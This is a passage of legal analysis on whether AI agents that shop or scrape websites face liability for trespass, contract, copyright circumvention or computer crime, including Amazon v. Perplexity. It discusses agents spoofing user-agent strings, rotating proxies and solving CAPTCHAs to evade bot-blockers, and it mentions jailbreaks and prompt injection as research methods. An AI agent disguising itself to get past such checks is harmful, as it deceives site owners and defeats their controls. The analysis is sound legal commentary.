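hiQ also accepted liability for trespass and misappropriation, and conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA. These concessions tell us little about what a court would have decided. Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, describes hiQ as already defunct, so it had little business left to defend. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) adds that the concessions set no precedent, because the parties agreed them between themselves. Ropes & Gray cite the settlement as evidence that owners can win without the CFAA. The October ruling on breach is better evidence, since a judge reached it after hearing both sides.

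### Could one user's agent commit trespass?

Trespass to chattels protects movable property, including computers, from interference. An owner can use it against someone who never agreed to any terms.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the defendant ran a website that compared listings from many auction sites. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and accounted for roughly 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Although this hadn't crashed eBay's servers, the federal judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. He reasoned that other companies would otherwise copy it, and that their combined traffic could crash the servers.

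California's highest court set a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. Intel complained about the distraction and the time it spent trying to block him. The court ruled 4–3 against Intel because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Under this test, an owner must show harm to the system or a real threat of it.

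A single user's agent would be unlikely to cause that much harm. Suppose a grocer's website receives 10 million requests a day, and an agent makes 300 requests each time it shops. To match Bidder's Edge's share of traffic, the agent would have to shop 500 times a day. Even then, the grocer would need evidence that the traffic slowed its servers or threatened to. An agent stuck reloading a page on a small shop's website might do real damage, and so might a tester who ran thousands of trials there at once.

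Together, one developer's agents could easily reach that level. In the same example, 500 customers each sending an agent once a day would be enough. The owner would then need to persuade a court to add their visits together and hold the developer responsible for the total. The developer could answer that many of these customers would otherwise have visited themselves, so only the extra traffic should count. Pattison and colleagues think that reports of heavy agent traffic make such claims more promising, but they note that suits remain rare because owners must show harm.

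Goldman doubts that there is an easy answer. He argues that server owners need a legal right to fend off hostile attacks, but that they will use any right the law gives them too broadly. The test in *Hamidi* limits how broadly they can use this one.

### Limits on what the terms can forbid

Terms may not apply to a visitor who hasn't logged in. Bright Data, an Israeli company, collects and sells data from public web pages. It had accounts on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta sued it for breaking their terms. In January 2024 Judge Chen, who had also heard the hiQ case, ruled for Bright Data. He read Meta's terms as covering only what people do as users of the services, and found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the case the following month.

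The ruling in *Meta v. Bright Data* depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so it is narrower than the boundary between public and private data that Pattison and colleagues take it to mark. Another owner can write terms that cover everyone who opens a page, although it must then prove that people without accounts agreed to them. The ruling might help an agent that compares prices while logged out, but it would not help one that places an order in a customer's account.

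Copyright law can override a contract claim. X also sued Bright Data, and Judge William Alsup dismissed the case in May 2024. X's users own the copyright in most of their posts, and Alsup held that X's use of its terms to control who could copy and sell those posts conflicted with the federal copyright system. He also dismissed X's trespass claim because X had not convincingly alleged that scraping had harmed its servers. In November 2024 he let X try again with claims about strain on its servers, but not with claims about the sale of data.

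Courts in other parts of the United States disagree about how often copyright displaces a contract. Arguing that it displaces the grocer's terms would not help the grocery agent much anyway, because the grocer objects to an automated customer using its shop, whether or not the agent copies anything of value.

Consumer law protects users from some one-sided terms. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance that disadvantages the consumer. The directive gives disproportionately high compensation as an example, so a large fixed charge for sending an agent to a shop would be open to challenge. A plain ban on agents is easier to defend, especially if the owner can point to fraud or server load. Californian courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is unfair both in its content and in how the owner imposed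 it.

In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments, such as the bans on reviews that Network Associates once used. The EU directive does not protect a developer or a company that tests agents, since neither is a consumer. Even a customer who gets a ban struck out gains only a defence against a claim for breach, and the owner can still block her agent.

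## Can copyright law keep an agent out of a program?

Unlike a contract, copyright binds people who never agreed to it, so an owner could use it to sue an agent's developer that never accepted any terms. In the United States, the owner could seek up to $150,000 for each work without proving a loss. The leading American decision on bots largely ruled out such suits in 2010, but it left owners a related claim against anyone who gets past a technical barrier. In July 2026, two trial judges considered whether that claim covers a system for blocking bots.

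### Why running a program involves copyright

A computer copies a program into its working memory (RAM) to run it. American and EU law can treat that temporary copy as a copy for copyright purposes, and only the copyright owner may make copies or let others make them. A person who opens a word processor therefore needs permission, which normally comes from the licence. If the licence doesn't cover what she is doing, her copy may infringe even if she paid for the program.

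American copyright law lets people who own their copy of a program make the copies needed to run it, but most customers don't own theirs. In the Ninth Circuit, a customer holds only a licence if the copyright owner calls the agreement a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software, and places notable limits on its use. Commercial licences usually meet all three conditions.

An online shop's main program stays on the shop's servers, so a visitor never copies it, but her browser copies the page's text, pictures and scripts. Her agent's browser copies them too.

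### Why Glider's users did not infringe

Glider, the *World of Warcraft* bot, worked much like a computer-use agent. It moved the mouse and pressed keys, so a character could gain experience while the user was away. It did not alter or copy the game's software. Its maker, MDY, had sold 120,000 licences by September 2008.

Blizzard argued that these customers were infringing its copyright:

1. The game copies itself into the player's RAM whenever it runs.
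2. The player may make that copy only because Blizzard has licensed it.
3. Blizzard's terms forbid bots, so a player who runs Glider has gone outside the licence.
4. The player's copy therefore infringes, and MDY is liable for encouraging the infringement.

The trial court agreed. On appeal, in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Judge Callahan (2010), writing for the Ninth Circuit, accepted the first two steps but rejected the third. Some licence terms are conditions, which limit the permission itself, so a user who breaks one may be copying without permission. The rest are covenants, or promises, and breaking one is only a breach of contract. Blizzard's terms did not make the licence depend on obeying the ban on bots, so the ban was a covenant.

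Better drafting would not have saved Blizzard's claim. Callahan also required a link between the broken term and something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. She borrowed another court's example of a licence to make one copy of a book on condition that the licensee doesn't read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes, but one who makes a single copy and reads it to the end has only broken the contract, because copyright doesn't cover reading. Without the required link, she wrote, a software owner could turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement.

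An agent that clicks through a spreadsheet program on its user's laptop is in much the same legal position as Glider. If the licence bans agents, the user has broken a promise, and the owner has only the contract claims it would have for any other broken term. But an agent could be worse off than Glider in two ways.

Callahan noted that a customer who keeps using software without making the required payments "arguably" infringes copyright. Some owners charge for each bot, as Microsoft does for unattended automation. A company that ran an agent without buying the extra licence might therefore face a copyright claim as well as a bill for the licence.

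A platform owner whose licence excluded automated screen capture would have a better copyright argument against an agent than Blizzard had against Glider. Glider had no function for taking screenshots, and Blizzard produced no evidence that its users took them. A computer-use agent may send a screenshot to another company's server at every step. Each image reproduces the text and artwork on display, and reproduction is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The developer could answer that this is fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying. That defence seems reasonable if the image helps the model find the checkout button and the developer then deletes it, but it would be weaker if the developer kept the images to train its next model. No court appears to have decided the point.

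### The European right to study a program

The EU's Software Directive also treats loading and running a program as acts that may need the owner's permission. But anyone with a right to use a copy may "observe, study or test" how the program functions to work out the ideas and principles behind it. They may do this while loading, displaying, running or storing the program in ways they are entitled to. The directive voids contract terms that take away this right. The United Kingdom kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU.

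*SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) shows how far the right extends. SAS sold statistical software, and its customers wrote scripts that only that software could run. World Programming wanted to build a competing program that could run the same scripts, so it bought a version of SAS's software for learners and studied how the software behaved when run, without seeing the source code. SAS objected that the licence limited the software to "non-production" purposes.

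The EU's Court of Justice held that an owner cannot use a licence's purpose restrictions to stop someone from studying how a program works, provided that person does not infringe the owner's copyright. World Programming could imitate what SAS's software did because copyright does not protect a program's functions. SAS sued over the same conduct in the United States and won. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that World Programming had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering. The judgment came to about $79 million after the trial court tripled the damages under a state law on unfair practices.

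*Sony v Datel* (2024) concerned software that interferes with a running program. Datel sold add-ons for Sony's PlayStation Portable, including one that removed the limit on speed boosts in a racing game. The add-ons changed values that the game kept in memory, without altering its code. The Court of Justice held that the directive protects the code but not such values, as long as the values don't allow someone to reproduce the program.

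An agent changes values in memory when it fills in a form, just as a person does, so *Datel* makes it hard for an owner to argue that operating a program amounts to adapting it. The law is less settled for software that rewrites web pages. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent a dispute over an ad blocker back to a lower court, partly so that it could examine whether the code a page generates in the browser is itself protected.

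The right to study a program is meant for learning how that program works, so it helps a safety tester less than its wording suggests. A researcher who runs an agent in an accounting program is mainly studying the agent, not the accounting program. She has a better claim if the agent is installed on her computer, because she can then say that the agent is the program she is studying. A clause in the agent's licence that stopped her from observing how it works would be void. But the right may not cover a downloaded model, because it is unsettled whether a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, count as a computer program.

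The directive applies even less to online services, because the right belongs to someone entitled to use a copy of the program. A shopper has no copy of the software on the grocer's servers, though she could argue that she may study the scripts her browser downloaded. EU law separately allows the temporary copies a browser makes when someone views a page. A screenshot sent to another company's server may not qualify, and neither rule requires the grocer to give an agent access.

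### What the ban on circumvention protects

Section 1201, which Congress passed in 1998, protects any measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It forbids people to circumvent such a measure or supply tools for doing so. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires someone to supply information or go through a process to reach the work. The copyright owner must have authorised the measure, but it need not be hard to defeat.

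Blizzard launched such a measure, Warden, in September 2005. It scanned the player's RAM for bots before letting the computer connect, then kept checking during play. Warden caught most Glider users at first. MDY rewrote Glider to load only after the first scan had finished, and began selling a $5-a-month subscription with extra protection from detection.

Callahan concluded that Warden protected only part of the game. The game's code and its hundreds of thousands of separate images and sounds were on the player's own disk, where anyone could open them without going through Warden, so Blizzard had no claim over access to them. But a player could reach the live game, with its changing scenes and other players, only through Blizzard's servers, and Warden controlled that access. The live game was itself a copyrighted work, so MDY was liable for selling a tool to get past Warden, even though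 its customers had not infringed any copyright.

Another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, reads section 1201 more narrowly. In a 2004 case, a maker of garage-door openers tried to stop a rival from selling a compatible remote control, arguing that the remote bypassed the lock on its copyrighted software. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because opening the door did not infringe any copyright. If courts in the Ninth Circuit agreed, a customer's agent that only placed an order would usually be safe. Callahan considered this reasoning at length but declined to follow it, saying that the text Congress wrote did not allow it.

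The rule on tools covers a product if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for circumvention. A general shopping agent probably doesn't meet the first two tests, since it has plenty of other uses. The third depends on what the developer tells customers, so advertising the agent as undetectable would be risky. The rule against the act of circumvention applies regardless of the agent's other uses.

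### Two rulings on Google's bot-blocker

SerpApi sells automated access to Google's search results. Google tries to stop such access with SearchGuard, which sends visitors CAPTCHAs and small JavaScript tests that run in the web page. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi for circumventing SearchGuard. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google accuses the company of disguising its programs and reselling content that Google licenses from others.

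On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal trial court in northern California dismissed Google's whole complaint. The claim failed permanently for results pages that contain nothing protected by copyright. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* reports that she let Google try again over results that include copyrighted material, such as licensed pictures, provided it alleged that the owners of that material had authorised SearchGuard to protect it.

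In August, Google filed a new complaint that added allegations about what content owners had demanded from Google and what Google had promised them (PPC Land, *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*, 2026). SerpApi (2026) asked the judge on 24 August to dismiss this version too, arguing that Google had not quoted or disclosed the agreements it relied on. The court scheduled a hearing for 29 September but does not appear to have ruled by early December.

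Reddit did better in New York. It alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results and write answers from them. Later in July, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of Reddit's section 1201 claims to continue, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains. He distinguished Google's case because Reddit had given details of its agreement with Google, including a duty to protect Reddit's content, which made it plausible that Reddit had authorised SearchGuard.

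SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text that any person could read. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. This reasoning matters for agents because most bot-blockers let people onto a page but keep programs out. It is also hard to reconcile with Callahan's treatment of the game files on a player's disk. A defendant might argue that Reddit's posts, like those files, are available another way, on Reddit's own site, although that site may have its own barriers.

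Perplexity might itself have circumvented SearchGuard, even though SerpApi supplied the tool. Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the searches and set the terms on which the tool got past the measure. An agent developer that rents remote browsers from a specialist could face the same argument.

Both rulings came before trial, and Engelmayer had to assume that Reddit's factual allegations were true. Neither trial judge's decision binds other courts, and neither case involved an agent working inside a customer's own account.

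### Would a customer's agent circumvent anything?

A password system is the standard example of a measure that controls access, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024). But most trial courts have held that entering a valid password does not circumvent the system, even without permission to use that password. The woman ordering groceries could therefore give her agent her login without much risk under section 1201, though the grocer's terms might still forbid it.

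Requests that a program can ignore are not access controls. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that crawling a site against the instructions in robots.txt did not violate section 1201. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes it as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. By the same reasoning, Amazon's rule that agents must put "Agent" in their user-agent strings is not an access control by itself. But if Amazon's systems check the string and block agents, an agent that poses as ordinary Chrome is easier to accuse of circumvention. Reddit's complaint against SerpApi included an allegation about fake user-agent strings.

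Agents face more legal risk when a site uses a CAPTCHA. In the 2007 Ticketmaster case, the court thought RMG had probably violated section 1201 by supplying software that got past the CAPTCHA on Ticketmaster's site. An agent that solves a CAPTCHA itself is open to the same argument. An agent that stops and asks its user to solve it is in a better position because a person has passed the test, though the owner may object that a program then accessed the site.

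The hardest case is an agent in an ordinary browser that the grocer's blocker examines and lets through by mistake. This looks less like circumvention than Glider did, because the agent went through the check, whereas MDY loaded Glider after Warden's scan. If the grocer later improved its blocker and the developer altered the agent to avoid detection, the case would look much more like Glider.

The grocer would also need a copyrighted work behind the barrier. Its own photographs and recipes would qualify, but not its prices or stock levels. If most of its pictures came from food manufacturers, it might, like Google, need to show that the manufacturers had authorised the blocker.

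### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from the rule against circumvention. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported an exemption for studies of AI "trustworthiness". They wanted to test AI systems for bias, harmful output and similar faults without risking claims under section 1201. The Copyright Office considered the proposal as it applied to generative AI systems that companies run as online services.

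It refused, mainly because it thought that section 1201 did not apply to the methods the researchers had described:

- New accounts. A researcher who opens another account after a ban uses valid credentials, so she has not circumvented the login. Hacking the login system would be different.
- Rate limits. These cap the number of requests a user can send in a given time. A program that waits and tries again is complying with the limit. Switching between network addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, though the Office had little evidence about it.
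- Jailbreak prompts. These are requests worded to get an answer that a model's safeguards should prevent. The model processes them like any other prompt, and the safeguards do not control access to a work.
- Fine-tuning. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, but the Office doubted that those safeguards were access controls in the first place.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these exemptions, agreed about most of this but disagreed about some jailbreaks. It thought that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumventing a technical measure.

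The Office also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. In one study, researchers limited their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attacks led to account suspensions. The image generator Midjourney banned another researcher, who opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own services, and an exemption would indeed not have kept these accounts open. But the Office asked for examples and gave little weight to general statements that the law deters researchers, even though a project that someone drops after talking to a lawyer rarely leaves a public record.

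IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official, Suzy Wilson, as saying that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research. Supporters of the exemption took some comfort from the reasoning. Writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, people close to the Hacking Policy Council said that researchers threatened under section 1201 could now answer that the threat was baseless, but noted that an opinion about the law's scope is weaker than an exemption.

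They list prompt injection among the methods that the Office cleared. The Office analyzed only jailbreak prompts, but its reasoning should cover prompt injection too, since the model processes planted text like any other text. That reasoning helps a tester who attacks an agent's own safeguards, but not one trying to get the agent past a shop's CAPTCHA, because the Office considered research on AI systems and not on the websites they visit.

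The Copyright Office's view does not bind the courts, and the New York ruling seems to cast doubt on its lenient treatment of changing network addresses. Reddit alleged that SerpApi used proxies, which hide a visitor's real address, to get past SearchGuard, and Judge Engelmayer let the claim go ahead. Section 1201 may therefore apply to a tester who rotates addresses to avoid a site's blocker.

An existing exemption protects security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with the system owner's authorization. The Copyright Office declined to interpret it as covering research on AI trustworthiness. Other protections for researchers lie outside copyright law.

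The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out the timetable for the round of exemptions now under way. On 28 October 2026 the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh. It grouped that exemption and the proposals for new or broader ones into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office granted no exemption for AI trustworthiness research in 2024, so there is none to renew, and the deadline for proposing a new one passed on 24 August 2026.

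## When is unwanted automated access a computer crime?

In the United States, breaking a website's terms is not usually a crime by itself. Entering a password-protected account after the website's owner has refused access can be a crime, even if the account holder agreed. American courts made this distinction in cases about social networks and a police database, before people began using AI agents to shop for them. The British offence is broader, while the minimum set by EU law is narrower.

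### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The CFAA contains several offences, including damaging a computer and using one for extortion. The offence most relevant to agents is obtaining information through unauthorized access. An owner who sues over it usually has to prove five things, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists:

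- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- The defendant had no authorization, or exceeded it.
- The defendant obtained information as a result.
- The computer was a "protected computer".
- The access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The type of computer is rarely in dispute. *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, published by govinfo, includes any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce in its definition of a protected computer, so an online shop's servers qualify. It is also easy to show that an agent obtained information, since it does so whenever it loads a page. Most of the argument is about authorization, which Congress never defined. Congress did define exceeding authorized access as entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information that one isn't entitled to obtain or alter.

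Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. It also includes lost revenue, but only if an interruption of service caused it. A grocer therefore couldn't count advertising revenue lost because an agent ignored its ads while the site was working normally. It might still reach $5,000 by counting the hours its employees spent investigating and responding, as Facebook did in its case against Power Ventures. In 2021 the Supreme Court said the statute's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files, which gives developers an argument against counting those hours.

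Prosecutors don't have to prove any loss for the basic offence.

### Why owners would rather use the CFAA than a contract

Breach of contract carries no prison sentence, but a first offence under this part of the CFAA carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Most agent developers are businesses, so the higher maximum could easily apply to them. Platform owners can't bring a prosecution, and federal prosecutors have their own policy on researchers, but a lawyer's letter about a federal crime is harder to ignore than one about a breach of contract.

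The CFAA also applies to people who never agreed to the owner's terms, so an owner can sue an agent's developer without proving that the developer accepted a contract or induced customers to break one. The owner can ask for an injunction as well as money. Company executives may be liable too. In the Power Ventures case, the courts held the chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable for his company's actions.

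Karr, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) supported Perplexity against Amazon in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, warning that owners could use this power against their critics. A company that suspected a journalist of looking for fraud on its website could send a letter forbidding access and then threaten civil and criminal liability.

The criminal penalties also give judges a reason to read the statute narrowly, because its words mean the same thing in a civil suit as in a prosecution. A judge who rules for a shop against an agent's developer may also be deciding what an ordinary customer could go to prison for. The Ninth Circuit had this in mind in 2012 when it held that breaking an employer's rules on computer use was not a CFAA offence. David Nosal, a recruiter, had been charged after former colleagues used their logins to take data for him from their employer's database.

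### How Facebook overrode its users' consent

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website where people could manage their contacts from several social networks. Its users authorised it to enter their Facebook accounts and carry out tasks for them, much as the grocery customer authorises her agent. For a promotion, Power also used their accounts to send their friends messages advertising Power.com.

Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter naming six terms of use that Power had allegedly broken. It also tried to block Power's network addresses, and Power took steps to get around the blocks. Facebook sued after negotiations failed, but it never suspended the accounts of the users who had given Power access.

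In July 2016 the Ninth Circuit decided that Power had violated the CFAA, but only by continuing after the letter. Mondaq's *The Law and Business of Social Media* (2016) explains that until then, Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough. The letter withdrew whatever permission Power had, and the users could not restore it. A breach of a website's terms, "without more", does not violate the CFAA, according to the court's own summary, reproduced in Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Vachani* (2016).

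The judges compared Power to someone who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. He needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's. A commentary titled *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016) argues that this analogy lacks nuance. The analogy also makes the owner's refusal look more reasonable than it may be, because a bank has an obvious reason to turn away a man with a gun, while the ruling applies equally to a website owner who turns away a competitor.

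Power's lawyers, Anderson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), asked the court to reconsider in *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*. They argued that an agent ordinarily has the legal authority of the person it acts for, so Power was entitled to do what its users could do. They also warned that a user who lets an unwelcome service into her account might be guilty of aiding and abetting it. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy asked why terms should matter more when they arrive in a letter than when a visitor reads them on the website. The court answered that Power had no contract with Facebook to break, which is odd because Facebook's letter accused Power of breaking its terms.

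The best defence of the ruling is that Power, unlike the millions of people who break terms they have never read, knew that Facebook wanted it to stop. Even so, the ruling lets an owner turn a mere breach of its terms into a possible crime by sending a letter.

The Ninth Circuit left its CFAA decision in place, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review it in October 2017 (*Power Ventures, Inc. v. Facebook, Inc.*). A week before the original ruling, the Ninth Circuit had also upheld Nosal's conviction on other charges. His former colleagues had since left the firm and lost their access, so they borrowed a current employee's password with her permission. A dissenting judge objected that the majority's reasoning could make it a crime to log in to a friend's Facebook account at the friend's request. The two decisions meant that a developer whose servers log in with a customer's password could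 not use the customer's consent as a defence once the platform owner had refused access.

### Are the gates up or down?

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He used his own valid login, but department rules allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access.

The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction in June 2021 by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed to access the database he used, so his improper reason for using it was irrelevant. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. It reasoned that if workers could commit a crime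 merely by breaking rules about purpose, the CFAA would cover a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, called the decision a major victory for people who want a narrow CFAA. Kerr, a law professor who had helped write Power's petition, was one of them. But a footnote in the decision left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found this odd, since most of the opinion seems to require defeating a technical barrier.

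It is also unclear which technical barriers count. A password is the obvious example of a gate. Goldman, in *Do We Even Need the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act (CFAA)?*, suggests that blocking a network address might close a gate to that address, but wonders whether the gate would also be closed to the same visitor using a new address. He doubts that the decision gives robots.txt more force.

An agent that logs in to the grocery customer's account with her real password is using access that she is authorized to have. The agent's developer can argue that *Van Buren* makes the grocer's ban irrelevant, because the ban restricts only how she uses that access. The grocer can reply that the developer was never authorized, and that it said so in its letter. *Van Buren* doesn't resolve this, because the police sergeant was using his own login and nobody had told him to stay out of the database.

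### Pages that anyone can open

The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn in light of *Van Buren*. In April 2022, Judge Berzon again concluded in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* that hiQ probably hadn't violated the CFAA by scraping public profiles, even though LinkedIn had ordered it to stop.

Facebook had won a similar case against Power, but Power had entered password-protected accounts, while anyone with a browser could open the LinkedIn profiles that hiQ copied. According to the opinion, a computer that hosts a public website "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place" (quoted in National Law Review's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*). If nobody needs permission to visit a site, its owner can't make one visitor's access unauthorized by withdrawing permission.

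The court was deciding whether to keep a temporary injunction in place, so it said only that access to public data was likely lawful under the CFAA. Its reasoning would protect an agent that compares the grocer's prices without logging in, even after a warning letter, but not one that opens the customer's order history.

Many agents log in and then, during the same visit, look at product pages that anyone could have seen. Karr and colleagues argue that the CFAA shouldn't cover those public pages merely because the user was logged in. That seems right if the login didn't change what the agent could see, but a shop that shows its customers personal prices could argue that it did.

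### Software that reads what the user has already received

*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) raised the more basic issue of whether the defendant had accessed Meta's computers at all. BrandTotal collected data about online advertising through a browser extension that people installed. As a user looked at Facebook, the extension passively recorded information that Meta had already sent to the user's computer.

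A federal trial court in California declined to hold BrandTotal liable under the CFAA for this. Ropes & Gray quotes the decision as saying that the extension was not "accessing" or "communicating with Meta's servers". Under the CFAA, the owner's permission matters only if a company has accessed the owner's computer.

An agent that summarises a page already open in its user's browser is in much the same position. But a shopping agent also clicks links and buttons, and each click may cause the browser to send the shop a new request. *BrandTotal* did not establish who makes that request for CFAA purposes. The Ninth Circuit addressed the issue in August 2026, in the dispute over Perplexity's Comet.

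### Researchers who break the terms on purpose

Some research requires giving websites false information. The plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr* were academics who wanted to find out whether job websites discriminated by race or gender. They planned to create profiles for imaginary applicants, which would break the websites' terms, and compare the results. They feared prosecution, so they sued the US government before starting.

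In March 2020, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., decided that breaking the websites' terms would not violate the CFAA. The websites let anyone create an account, so false details in a profile did not make the access unauthorized. If breaking the terms were a crime, he wrote, the law would risk turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". He dismissed the case because what the academics planned to do would not be a crime under the CFAA.

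The ruling helps people who test agents, because they may also need to use fictitious customers. But it doesn't bind other courts, and no website had sent the academics a letter forbidding their work. A tester in California who received such a letter would have to worry about liability under *Power Ventures*.

### Would British or EU law catch the agent?

Suppose the grocer's terms ban agents and the customer sends one anyway, using her own password. The American cases suggest that breaking the terms is not by itself a federal crime. Her risk of criminal liability is higher in the United Kingdom.

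Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data. The offender must know that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone got past a security measure, obtained information or caused a loss. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access of that kind nor has consent from someone who does. The grocer consented to the customer logging in, but a prosecutor could argue that access through an agent is a different kind of access. The customer would have a good defence if she had never read the ban. She would find it harder to deny knowing about the ban if her agent had shown her a message like the one Amazon sent to Muse's users and she had told the agent to continue.

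The British offence could also cover the agent's developer. It requires causing "a computer" to perform a function, and that computer can be the customer's laptop. A developer whose servers send click instructions to the customer's browser might therefore commit the offence without contacting the grocer's servers directly. No British court appears to have applied the Act to a customer's AI agent.

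EU law poses less risk of criminal liability. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system "without right", but only where the offender infringes a security measure, and states may exempt minor cases. Its preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. An agent that logs in normally but breaks the grocer's terms should therefore fall outside the directive's offence, although member states can pass stricter laws.

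A developer whose agent disguises itself to get past the grocer's bot-blocker has less protection. The directive doesn't define "security measure", so a prosecutor could argue that the blocker is one. The developer could answer that the blocker only sorts traffic and that the customer's password protects her account. In a British case, the disguise would also hurt the developer because it suggests the developer knew the agent was unwelcome.

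## What did the courts decide in Amazon v. Perplexity?

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide how the CFAA applies to an AI agent. It held that when someone shops on Amazon with Perplexity's Comet browser, the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity probably doesn't. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its hacking claims, and shoppers could keep using Comet on Amazon. The ruling depends on how Comet works, and Amazon has since accused Perplexity of misleading the court.

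### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet has three parts, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation described to the judges in its brief. An ordinary web browser runs on the user's computer. An optional agent, the Assistant, runs inside that browser. Perplexity's AI models run on the company's own servers. A shopping trip works like this:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
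3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out on the page, for instance by clicking a link.
5. The browser asks Amazon for the next page and displays it.

On this account, only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The user's password stays on her device. When she logs in, Amazon gives her browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies her, and the browser sends it back with each later request. Amazon's servers therefore receive requests from a logged-in customer whether she or the Assistant clicks.

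Perplexity may still see a customer's private Amazon pages. If she asks the Assistant about an old order, it may send Perplexity a screenshot of her order history. But Perplexity gets that image from her computer, not Amazon's, and the appeals court later based its decision on this difference.

### Why Amazon sued

The dispute began in November 2024, a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature then placed customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. According to the cease-and-desist letter from Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms.

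In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent operating in its store. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, and Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, who replied that Comet was not "agentic", according to Amazon's court complaint as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity, however, advertised Comet as an agent.

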